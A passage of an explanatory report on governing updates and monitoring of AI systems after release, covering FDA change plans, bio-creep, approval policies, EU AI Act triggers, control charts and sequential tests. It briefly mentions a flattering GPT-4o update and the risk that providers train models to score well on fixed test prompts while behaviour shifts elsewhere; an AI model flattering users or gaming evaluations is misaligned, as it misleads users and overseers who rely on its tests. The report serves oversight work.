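At the other extreme, an operator accepts every change that its developers or its provider consider an improvement. This does no harm until a bad update arrives, and then users are the first to discover it, as they were with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Developers also have reasons to change a product other than improving it. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) lists some from medicine. Competitors struggle to compare their products with one that keeps changing, a modified product may earn a longer patent, and customers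 pay more for something "new". A provider of language models may want to switch to a model that costs less to run.

### The American change plan

FDA's compromise is the *change plan*, which it calls a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits this three-part plan with the device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. FDA set out its recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current edition in August 2025.

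The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific, testable changes, with a reason for each. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The *modification protocol* covers how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It specifies where new data will come from and how the manufacturer will keep test cases separate from training cases, retrain the model, release the update, and inform users. It also sets the pass marks in advance. FDA wants the tests to compare the modified device with both the original and the most recent version. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update.

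In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes affect one another, and describes their cumulative effect.

A plan can only include changes that keep the device's intended use and, in general, the same patients and conditions. Changing the plan itself also usually requires a new submission. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling a device that is legally adulterated or misbranded, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

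One of FDA's examples is intensive care software that analyses a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The reduction must be significant, and the new version's sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's. With a hypothetical original sensitivity of 90 per cent and a margin of 2 points, the manufacturer would have to show that every later version detects at least 88 per cent, however many updates came before it. A version that passes can go straight to hospitals.

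In another version of the example, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing advance predictions. The software may well be better, but the evidence that FDA reviewed doesn't cover the new claim.

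A listed change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carried it out. In FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the manufacturer retrains the model as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so the change requires a new submission.

### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4 per cent) had a change plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Public records for 72 per cent of the plans mentioned all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. Innolitics counted 30 plans among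 295 clearances in 2025, or 10 per cent, so use may be growing from a low base.

The researchers found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that some barrier to wider use remains unidentified. One possible barrier is that before its product goes on sale, a manufacturer has to know which improvements it will want in two years and how it will test them.

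At least one manufacturer has used such a plan. Its software, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

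The housing association could write its own change plan. The fifth part of its claim already briefly describes the kinds of change covered. For each kind, the association would add a test, a pass mark and the name of the person who may release the change. For example, after a correction to the handbook, somebody might rerun the regression questions that depend on the corrected page and check that no answer about gas has changed.

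A new model snapshot fits this scheme badly. FDA expects a manufacturer to describe what it will change, but the association can describe only how it will test the result, because the provider doesn't disclose how it changed the model. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also notes that FDA's plans don't permit unrestricted model replacement, new intended uses or autonomous learning.

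### Twenty updates that each pass

A plan that tests each update properly can still let an application get steadily worse. To show how, Feng and colleagues begin with a rule for when one version is an acceptable replacement for another. Let m(f) be the performance of version f on some measure, and let ε be the non-inferiority margin for that measure. A new version f′ is acceptable in place of f if

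m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε on every measure, and m(f′) > m(f) on at least one.

The new version may be slightly worse on some measures but must be better on at least one. This rule is stricter than an ordinary non-inferiority test, which would accept a version that was slightly worse on everything. It still allows sensible trades, such as a small loss of specificity for a large gain in sensitivity.

Suppose the association measures the share of urgent repairs that its assistant classifies as urgent and the share of routine repairs that it classifies as routine. Both start at 0.90, and the margin is 0.05. Each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

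| After update | Urgent repairs recognised | Routine repairs left as routine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 |
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.9125 |
| 2 | 0.8875 | 0.8875 |
| 3 | 0.8625 | 0.9000 |
| 4 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 |
| 10 | 0.8375 | 0.8375 |
| 20 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |

Every update is acceptable compared with the previous version, because it lowers one measure by only half the margin and improves the other. But each pair of updates lowers both measures by 0.0125, so twenty updates lower both by 0.125, or two and a half times the margin. The assistant now misses 225 of every 1,000 urgent repairs instead of 100. This gradual decline is called *bio-creep*, and it can happen without bad faith. A team might make its product a little cheaper or simpler each time, or tune it too closely to the data it has.

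Comparing each update with the original version would have stopped the decline at the second, which is worse than the original on both measures. Even an ordinary non-inferiority test against the original would have stopped it at the seventh, when the share of urgent repairs recognised would have fallen by 0.0625.

### Six approval policies

Comparing every update only with the original can miss later declines. If the assistant improves to 0.95 over its first year, a later version that performs at 0.91 still beats the original, so the association could lose most of the improvement without failing a test.

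Feng and colleagues compared six policies in simulations of a medical classifier, with a margin of 0.05 and 50 runs of each scenario. In the first scenario, the developer's proposals gradually get worse, as in the example above. In the second, proposals improve for fifteen rounds, then alternate between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of improving. In the third, every proposal improves both sensitivity and specificity by 4 percentage points over the version in use. The table shows specificity, and the results for sensitivity were almost the same.

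| Policy | New version must be acceptable compared with | Gradual decline: at the end | Ups and downs: at the end | Large improvements: average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing, every update passes | No better than guessing | 0.712 | 0.790 |
| Reset | The last approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.770 |
| Baseline | The original version | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| BAC | All earlier approved versions, within an error budget | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.753 |
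| BABR | The same, but proven improvements restore the budget | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.757 |
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.682 |

Reset compares each proposal only with the last version, and under gradual decline it let specificity fall from 0.787 to 0.719. It did very well in the second scenario, probably because it immediately rejects proposals that are worse on both measures. It is vulnerable mainly to updates that improve one measure while worsening the other. Such updates are common with language models, whose new versions often write better but follow a format less reliably.

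Baseline handled the gradual decline but gave up much of the improvement in the second scenario. Fixed was the safest policy when every proposal was bad but the worst in the other two scenarios. The two policies with an error budget avoided serious losses in all three scenarios but were slow to adopt good updates.

### Testing against every earlier version

Under the bad approval count (BAC) policy, a new version must be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. Approving a version that doesn't meet this condition is a bad approval. No test on a sample of cases can rule out bad approvals, so the policy limits their expected number. This limit is an error budget for mistaken approvals, whereas the error budget that software teams use covers failures in service.

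Each proposal gets a test with a small chance of passing a bad version by luck. In the simulations, these chances could add up to at most 0.2 over any fifteen rounds, or about 0.013 per proposal if split evenly. Reset uses 0.05 every time, so fifteen bad proposals in a row would lead to up to 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 mistaken approvals on average. As older tests drop out of the fifteen-round window, their share of the 0.2 becomes available again. Without the window, the policy would eventually use up its 0.2 and then approve almost nothing.

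Comparing a proposal with ten old versions doesn't require ten times the allowance, because under the policy the comparisons run in order from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure. A bad version can be accepted only if it passes the test against the first earlier version that it can't acceptably replace, and that test already limits the chance of this happening.

BABR restores budget when a version proves better than the last one that set a new benchmark. The policy counts proven improvements instead of approvals because a company could otherwise earn budget by alternating between two versions of about equal quality.

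This protection also delays good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, the BAC policy ended with almost the same specificity as approving every update (0.801 against 0.803), but its average over the whole period was lower (0.753 against 0.790) because users waited longer for each improvement. In another scenario, where the developer retrained the same model on more and more data, average sensitivity was 0.825 under BAC and 0.922 when every update was approved.

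For a small operator the delay could be very long. Suppose two versions of the assistant disagree on 5 per cent of urgent repairs, and the new one is better by 0.0125 overall. To have an 80 per cent chance of proving this, the association would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 / 0.0125² ≈ 2,500

urgent repairs, even if both versions answer the same questions. The association gets only 6,000 questions of all kinds in a year. It would do better to save up small improvements and release them together, since a larger gain is easier to prove. If a combined release turns out worse, though, somebody has to find out which of the changes is to blame.

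The policy also assumes that the operator can always keep the old version. If the provider retires a snapshot, the association has to choose between a new model and having officers answer the questions themselves. A new model that does slightly worse than the old one may still be the better choice, but the association should then openly lower its claim instead of treating the update as a pass. It can compare new models with retired versions only by using stored answers.

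Feng and colleagues don't think any automatic policy can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts carry out a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

### When the population shifts

An error budget works only if past data predict how versions will compare in future. Feng and colleagues tested this with proposed versions that were all worse on average than the one in use, but whose performance rose and fell over time. When all versions rose and fell together, the BAC policy still rejected nearly all the bad ones. When a new version peaked while the old one was at its lowest, the policy approved bad versions because they looked better at that moment. It ended with a specificity of 0.632, compared with 0.772 for a policy that never updated. These final figures exaggerate the damage, because the unchanged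 version was near a high point by then. Averaged over the whole period, the figures were 0.687 and 0.711, so the BAC policy still did worse than never updating.

The housing association could have this problem because tenants' questions change with the seasons. If it compares two prompts in January, when most questions are about frozen pipes, it may choose one that does badly on autumn's questions about damp and ventilation. Including last year's questions from every season in the regression test would help with changes that recur, but not with new kinds of change.

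*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates. It approves faster when recent approvals have turned out well and more cautiously when performance keeps dropping. It can also withhold an answer for a fixed penalty. In the association's case, an officer would then handle the question. With this option, the policy's average loss never exceeds the penalty for withholding every answer by more than a set margin.

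This guarantee holds only if the population changes by a limited amount from one round to the next and the operator learns the correct answers for a representative sample in every round. An operator that checks few answers can't meet the second condition. But being able to fall back on people is useful under any policy, because it limits the harm from a bad update that passed the tests.

### Triggers in law and for model providers

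The EU AI Act calls a change that restarts the process a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system then needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them during the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

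The exemption resembles the FDA's change plan, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description has to be. Depending on how exact the description is, the exemption could cover almost any change or almost none. Providers have no past decisions to guide them, because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

Abraham and Bucknall object that terms such as "substantial" rarely come with a measurable threshold. The European Commission has given an indicative threshold based on computing power for general-purpose models, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt uses no training compute but can still change every answer. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three triggers for model providers.

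| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider then does |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluates the model again in full |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts | Updates the documentation |
| Component | A change to the prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools or computing budget for answers | Logs and discloses the change within a fixed period |

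The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the provider knows when it has altered a filter without measuring anything. The other two need thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall give only illustrative ones. They also point out that a provider could train its models to do well on the fixed prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. Rotating the prompts or keeping some secret would reduce this problem but not remove it.

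For the provider, a component change leads only to disclosure, but an operator needs to do more. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to keep answers short was a component change, and it made the product worse. The association should run its regression test after any component change and use the result to decide what else is necessary. It can't do this for changes the provider doesn't announce, so it also needs a drift trigger, such as the hourly log probability check.

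### Gates run by the operator

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) leaves the decision to the organisation that uses the model. The organisation first writes a *production contract*, which states what the application must do, and then sorts its test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A *compatibility gate* compares the results for each category with the contract and blocks the update if any category falls short. The team can then adjust the prompt, change the workflow or fall back on another system, and run the tests again.

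In Chishti and colleagues' example, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95 per cent of tests on database tasks, format all its structured data correctly, and commit no security violations. A single overall score would let an improvement in one category hide a decline in another. Chishti and colleagues cite earlier work by Echterhoff and colleagues, who found that new versions often fail on particular tasks the old version could do, even when the average improves, and who called these cases negative flips.

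In their own small trial, they gave 25 prompts to seven Claude models through the public website, three to five times each. Database and login functions stayed consistent across versions, but formatting varied widely. For example, one model wrapped its output in extra data, and another wrote in the wrong programming language. One database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they suspected an unannounced update. With so few runs, ordinary randomness in the model's answers would explain the change equally well.

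They admit that they set their thresholds by intuition, and a gate set that way can easily be too strict and too lenient at once. Suppose a gate has ten categories, and chance alone gives an unchanged version a 5 per cent risk of failing each one. The probability that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the gate also allows zero violations in 30 security tests, a version that commits a violation 5 per cent of the time will still pass that check about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). A null test like Kaplan's would show how often the gate raises a false alarm.

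The categories shouldn't all count equally. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes comparing systems by their benefits minus their costs, but only if they stay within fixed limits on severe failures. Under this rule, no saving in officers' time could make up for an increase in the housing association's wrong answers about gas.

A gate must also be able to block an update. The operator can make this possible by pinning a model snapshot and testing its successor while the old version stays in service. If the application uses an alias instead, the new model may already be answering tenants when the gate runs, so the gate can only flag problems. *Statement 35* of the Australian government's AI standard requires public agencies to introduce new versions in stages, put every deployment through change management, and understand what automatic model updates do, including how to switch them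 off.

### Counting changed outcomes

For any of these triggers, the operator can measure the *share of changed outcomes* by running the old and new versions on the same cases and counting how many outcomes differ. Suppose the association does this with 300 questions, and ten answers go from right to wrong while two go from wrong to right. The share of changed outcomes is 12/300, or 4 per cent, and the net loss is 8/300, or 2.7 percentage points. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, ten or more of the twelve would be for the worse only about 2 per cent of the time, so the new version is probably worse on questions like these.

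The measure can reveal a change that doesn't show up in averages. In Larsen and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Transpara, the number of interval cancers with the top score barely changed, but the outcome changed for 47 of the 200 (23.5 per cent). A clinic that had learned which cancers the old version tends to miss would have had to learn this again for the new one. The count also saves work, because an officer can read the twelve changed answers in a few minutes instead of marking all 300 again.

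The count also needs a baseline from running the same version twice. If 3 per cent of outcomes change between those runs, a 4 per cent change after an update is barely above the noise, although ten changes for the worse and two for the better would still be suspicious. The association also has to define an outcome so that not every difference in wording counts as a change, because otherwise nearly every answer would change.

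The share of changed outcomes gives every change the same weight, however serious the mistake. It also misses changes between two wrong answers. If the old version told a tenant with a burst pipe to expect a plumber tomorrow, and the new one gives a date next month, both answers are wrong and the outcome counts as unchanged. The share doesn't cover questions outside the test, and it can't show how tenants or officers will respond to a new style of answer. Twenty updates that each change 1 per cent of outcomes could together change almost 20 per cent, so the association should calculate the share against the original version as well as the last one.

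### Common changes and the evidence they need

The table below combines these rules for an assistant like the housing association's, and no regulator or standards body has issued it. It assumes that the operator keeps stored questions, a regression test and a record of earlier answers. A release that combines several changes needs the evidence listed for each. If a change affects only part of an application, the rest can keep the label, just as Kubernetes gives each feature its own stage.

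| Change | Old evidence that still counts | New evidence needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Most of it, if the change plan covers this kind of edit | Regression test against the last version and the original. For edits outside the plan, officers also read a sample of live answers | Stays stable if the tests pass |
| New snapshot | The test questions, and part of the record from live use | Both versions on the same questions, several times each, including long conversations. Officers then read live answers | Provisional until the new record, with justified credit for the old one, supports the failure limit |
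| Fine-tune | The same as for a new snapshot | Comparison with the original model and with one trained only on sound examples, covering refusals and every reasoning setting. Then the same as for a new snapshot | The same as for a new snapshot |
| New tool | Evidence about written answers, if the regression test shows no change | Tests of wrong, repeated and failed actions. A person approves each action at first | Experimental for the tool, stable for the rest |
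| New user group | All evidence about existing users | Silent running on the new group's questions, with a separate failure limit for that group | Experimental for the new group only |
| New task | Very little for the new task | The full sequence from stored cases to a live trial, and a regression test of the old tasks | Experimental for the new task only |

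## Monitoring a stable application and withdrawing the label

The housing association can test a new prompt or snapshot before adopting it, but it gets no warning when tenants' habits change or a server develops a fault. Somebody therefore has to keep measuring the assistant after it is labelled stable, and the association has to decide beforehand which results would lead it to withdraw the label.

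### What to watch, and who should watch it

In April and May 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, which produced the six categories below. The examples and the suggested monitors for the housing association are illustrations.

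| Category | What the association could watch | Who could watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of repairs in the right class of urgency | Repairs officers |
| Operation | Failed requests, slow replies, late job records | IT staff |
| Human factors | Whether officers catch mistakes and tenants understand the answers | A manager outside the repairs team |
| Security | Messages that try to make the assistant break its rules | IT staff |
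| Compliance | Whether answers follow housing and data protection law | Legal staff |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of tenants wait longer for repairs | The board |

The report records what practitioners find difficult but doesn't test any monitoring method. NIST acknowledges that validated methods, best practices and a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. Participants said they often lacked correct answers to compare the AI's output with, and needed agreed baselines and thresholds. Logs were scattered across several systems, and surveys tended to attract only unhappy users. One participant was unclear what the plan was after monitoring found an anomaly, and another asked who could act on it.

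Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, which NIST takes as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. They matter a great deal when a person is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. Marcus Schabacker, head of the health care safety nonprofit ECRI, gave the example of a clinician who has to look at every X-ray an AI has interpreted. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), he argued that a brief glance doesn't tell the hospital how often its reviewers catch serious errors. The association could measure how often its officers catch errors by slipping ten answers it knows to be wrong into their queue each month and counting how many they correct.

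### A control chart for weekly checks

Factories have long used control charts to tell a real change from ordinary variation. Take an insurer whose sorting tool sends 4 per cent of claims to the wrong department, and whose clerks check 200 randomly chosen claims a week. Even if nothing changes, the weekly error rate will vary, with a standard error of

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

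The usual chart raises an alarm when the rate is more than three standard errors above the baseline. Here the limit is about 8.2 per cent, so an alarm requires at least 17 errors among the 200 claims.

If the true error rate doubles to 8 per cent, the clerks will find 16 errors in an average week, one fewer than it takes to trigger an alarm. The chart has only about a 43 per cent chance of catching the doubling in any given week, but about a 90 per cent chance of catching it within four weeks. Lowering the limit to two standard errors would raise the weekly chance to 74 per cent, but it would also raise the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing was wrong from 15 per cent to 81 per cent. The insurer would do better to check more claims. With 800 a week and the limit kept at three standard errors, the chart would catch the doubling in 98 per cent of weeks.

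Control charts work badly for rare errors. The association tolerates one wrong answer in 200 and gets about 115 questions a week, so its chart would raise an alarm at three wrong answers in a week. Even if officers checked every answer and the error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in only one week in nine. If the error rate stayed exactly at the tolerated level, there would still be about a two in three chance of a false alarm during the year. The association could instead chart the assistant's score on the difficult questions in its regression test, where mistakes are common enough for a chart to be useful, and investigate every confirmed mistake about gas individually.

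### Why looking often causes false alarms

A limit as wide as three standard errors makes sense because the insurer checks its chart 52 times a year. If an analyst ran an ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level on each week's claims, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent. Testing all the accumulated claims each week would lower that risk, but an analyst who keeps repeating an ordinary test as the data grow will eventually get a "significant" result by chance.

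A sequential test avoids this by limiting the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a monitor as valid at level α if that chance is at most α over an unlimited period. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets, the approach in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025). Suppose the insurer starts with a score of 1 and bets that the error rate has risen from 4 to 8 per cent. After each checked claim, it multiplies the score by

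0.08 / 0.04 = 2 if the tool sent the claim to the wrong department, or

0.92 / 0.96 ≈ 0.958 if it chose the right one.

If the error rate is still 4 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 = 1, so the bets are fair. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So if the insurer raises the alarm when the score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, even if it checks the score after every claim. If the error rate is already 8 per cent when the test begins, the score will reach 20 after about 200 claims on average, or one week.

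*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents. The operator can update the score after each document search, tool call or batch of runs. If the score crosses the limit, the operator can stop the agent, hand the task to a person or make the agent search again. The paper proves that the chance of a false alarm stays below the chosen level if the risk is acceptable at every step.

However, the score shrinks while the tool works well. After six good weeks it has typically fallen so far that a new fault would take about six more weeks to bring it up to 20. The insurer therefore has to start new tests regularly. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which monitors the calibration of credit-risk models, uses restarts of this kind. Each restart adds to the chance of a false alarm, which could be up to 19 per cent over a year with four tests that each have a 5 per cent allowance.

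Limiting false alarms also doesn't guarantee that the test will catch a real fault. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) presents a method that lets the operator choose whether to limit false alarms or missed detections. In its experiments on factual accuracy, the method kept missed detections close to the chosen level. But setting that level low made false alarms frequent, and more so for Claude than for Mistral, although Claude gave fewer incorrect answers. An operator with a good model may therefore have to accept many needless interruptions to avoid missing a failure.

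### Outcomes that arrive weeks late

All these calculations assume that the clerks know at once whether the tool chose correctly. If the insurer learns of a mistake only when a department returns the claim six weeks later, the three-error chart will detect a doubling after about eight weeks on average instead of two.

While it waits for outcomes, the insurer can watch more immediate signals, such as how often clerks override the tool or how many claims arrive with missing fields. In Kopanitsa's hospitals, missing inputs became more common as calibration declined. Like surrogate endpoints in drug trials, these signals may not track the outcome that matters. Overrides may rise because the tool is worse, or because a new supervisor has told the clerks to be careful. When the outcomes arrive, the insurer should check whether each signal moved before the errors did, and stop watching any that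 never does.

Checking a small number of cases promptly can make early signals more useful. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues called prediction-powered risk monitoring. It combines a model's predictions of outcomes with a small set of true outcomes to calculate a lower bound on the error rate, which remains valid however often the operator checks it. If this lower bound is above the tolerated rate, the operator has good evidence of a problem without waiting for all the outcomes. The insurer could have an experienced clerk review 50 claims a week straight away and use a second model to predict the outcomes of the rest.

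### When prevention makes a good model look wrong

Some outcomes are misleading even when they arrive on time, because staff have acted on the prediction. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. Nurses give all the flagged patients extra care, which prevents 40 of them from deteriorating.

| | If nobody acts on the warnings | After nurses act |
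|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 80 | 40 |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients it flags) | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value (share of flagged patients who deteriorate) | 53% | 27% |

The model flags the same patients in both columns. A manager who saw only the second column might switch the model off, and 40 more patients would then deteriorate.

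Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding*, propose a correction. They first estimate the model's effect on the outcome, which in this example is 40 fewer cases per 1,000 patients, or −0.04. From that they work out what would have happened without the model:

corrected positive predictive value = 0.267 + 0.04 / 0.15 ≈ 0.53

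corrected sensitivity = 1 − 0.02 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.80.

Here 0.15 is the share of patients the model flags, 0.02 is the share who deteriorate without being flagged, and 0.06 is the total share who deteriorate. Both results match the first column.

The hospital can't observe the effect directly, so it has to estimate how much the extra care lowers a patient's risk and how many more patients receive that care since the model arrived, then multiply the two. In the example, the care lowers the risk of those who get it by about 26.7 percentage points, and 15 per cent of patients now get it who did not before, so the effect is 0.267 × 0.15 = 0.04, or about 4 percentage points.

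In the simulations, the model's true performance never changed. When the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected estimates were too low, by about 40 per cent for sensitivity and about 65 per cent for positive predictive value. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, including one in which a new laboratory test also led doctors to treat more patients.

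Hospitals could also withhold the model's warnings from randomly chosen patients. This would give a fair comparison, but it becomes hard to justify once the warnings are part of normal care. Or they could watch only whether patients do better overall, but this can't distinguish a bad model from a good one that doctors ignore.

The correction depends on a good estimate of what the treatment does, and no test can prove that the estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients. It covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and assumes the model influences staff only through its alerts. Ansari and colleagues have shown that it works in simulations, which is weaker evidence than a trial in a working hospital. A vendor could also use the correction as an excuse, because almost any decline in performance could be attributed to staff preventing the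 outcome. The hospital should therefore estimate the treatment's effect before any decline appears.

This problem largely doesn't affect how the association sorts repairs, because an officer can tell from a tenant's message whether the repair was urgent, even if a plumber arrived in time to prevent a flood.

### How often medical AI is recalled

Recalls of medical devices provide some of the few counts of AI products that failed after release. A recall can mean a correction on site as well as removal from the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA (6.3 per cent) had been recalled by November 2024, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. Some 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year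 of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the usual route. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a slightly earlier cut-off and a different count, and found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8 per cent) had been recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. The most common problems in reports on the recalled devices concerned how people used them, and software faults were less common.

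Both studies looked for a link between recalls and missing clinical validation. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7). In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, 7.8 per cent of devices without clinical studies were recalled, compared with 2.6 per cent of devices with them. Much of that gap disappeared once they adjusted for other differences, such as whether the software came with hardware. For a typical device, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the intervals overlapped widely. Where information about studies was missing, the estimated risk was 1.39 times as high (interval 0.84 to 3.52), so the data are also compatible with no difference. Missing validation is probably a warning sign, but these studies don't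 establish how much a clinical study lowers the risk.

Recall rates probably understate failure, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can recall the device. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, almost all cleared AI devices have no linked study that tracked patient outcomes. A model whose calibration slowly declines, like those in Kopanitsa's study, might never appear in recall statistics.

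### What the FDA has done since 2025

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure how well AI devices perform in real use. It also asked which events trigger a closer look and how organisations define and respond to a decline in performance. The agency said it was gathering information, not proposing rules. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which covered monitoring after release among other topics (FDA, 2026). It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice (RAPS, *GenAI*). In September, the agency awarded Cognita Imaging a $1.29 million contract to study whether a "jury" of several language models can evaluate AI-written radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Messing's finding that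 one judge's opinion can distort a result supports using several, but the models in a jury may still miss the same errors.

The agency has also commissioned a way of tracking devices in hospitals, under a contract that ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. Useful results are therefore probably more than a year away. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025, so operators have to set their own limits for now. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to finalise the guidance in the fiscal year that ends in September 2027.

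### Rules for taking the label away

Operators should fix their thresholds for withdrawal in advance, as they would an error budget. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose a review if a model's AUROC falls by more than 5 per cent or its calibration slope moves by more than 20 per cent. The result is a yellow alert (investigate), an orange alert (recalibrate) or a red alert (return to the previous version). They tell hospitals to adjust the thresholds to their own patients and tolerance for risk. Applied to the figures for Kopanitsa's four systems, the two thresholds would eventually have flagged three, but none in the first six months. Tighter limits would give hospitals an earlier warning but also more false alarms.

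Since any alarm may be false, the first response should take little effort and be easy to reverse. When the association's chart crosses its limit, officers can go back to reading every answer that same day while someone investigates. This suspends the label's benefit without deciding whether the claim behind it was wrong. If the officers confirm that the failure rate is above its limit, the association withdraws the label and the assistant becomes experimental again. After a confirmed mistake about a gas leak, officers should immediately go back to reading every answer about gas, without waiting for the chart to cross its limit.

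Suspending an application works only if an earlier version or a manual procedure can replace it. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o, even though it still had the model. The association's previous snapshot may no longer be available, or its officers may have forgotten the manual procedure. The association can find out by rehearsing, for example by switching the assistant off for one working day twice a year and timing how long tenants wait. Restoring an earlier version helps only if an update caused the problem. If tenants have started to ask different questions, the old version may do just as badly, and the officers have to take over the work.

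The association can often suspend the label for just one group of users. If the assistant fails tenants who write English as a second language, officers can read the answers to those tenants before they go out and leave the rest unread. The association should make sure this check doesn't make those tenants wait longer. Monitoring more groups, however, produces more false alarms. If the insurer kept ten separate charts like the one above, each with 200 checked claims a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would rise from 15 to about 80 per cent. This is another reason to choose a first response that takes little effort.

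Users need to know when the label is withdrawn. European law requires device manufacturers to issue *field safety notices* about corrective actions, and national regulators publish them. Ren and colleagues found 179 such notices for 39 of their 903 devices, about problems ranging from labelling errors to faulty algorithms. In its own notice, the association should state what went wrong, the dates and kinds of question affected, and where tenants can now get an answer. It should also reread the answers it sent in that period, because some tenants may still be following wrong advice, such as to wait for a plumber.

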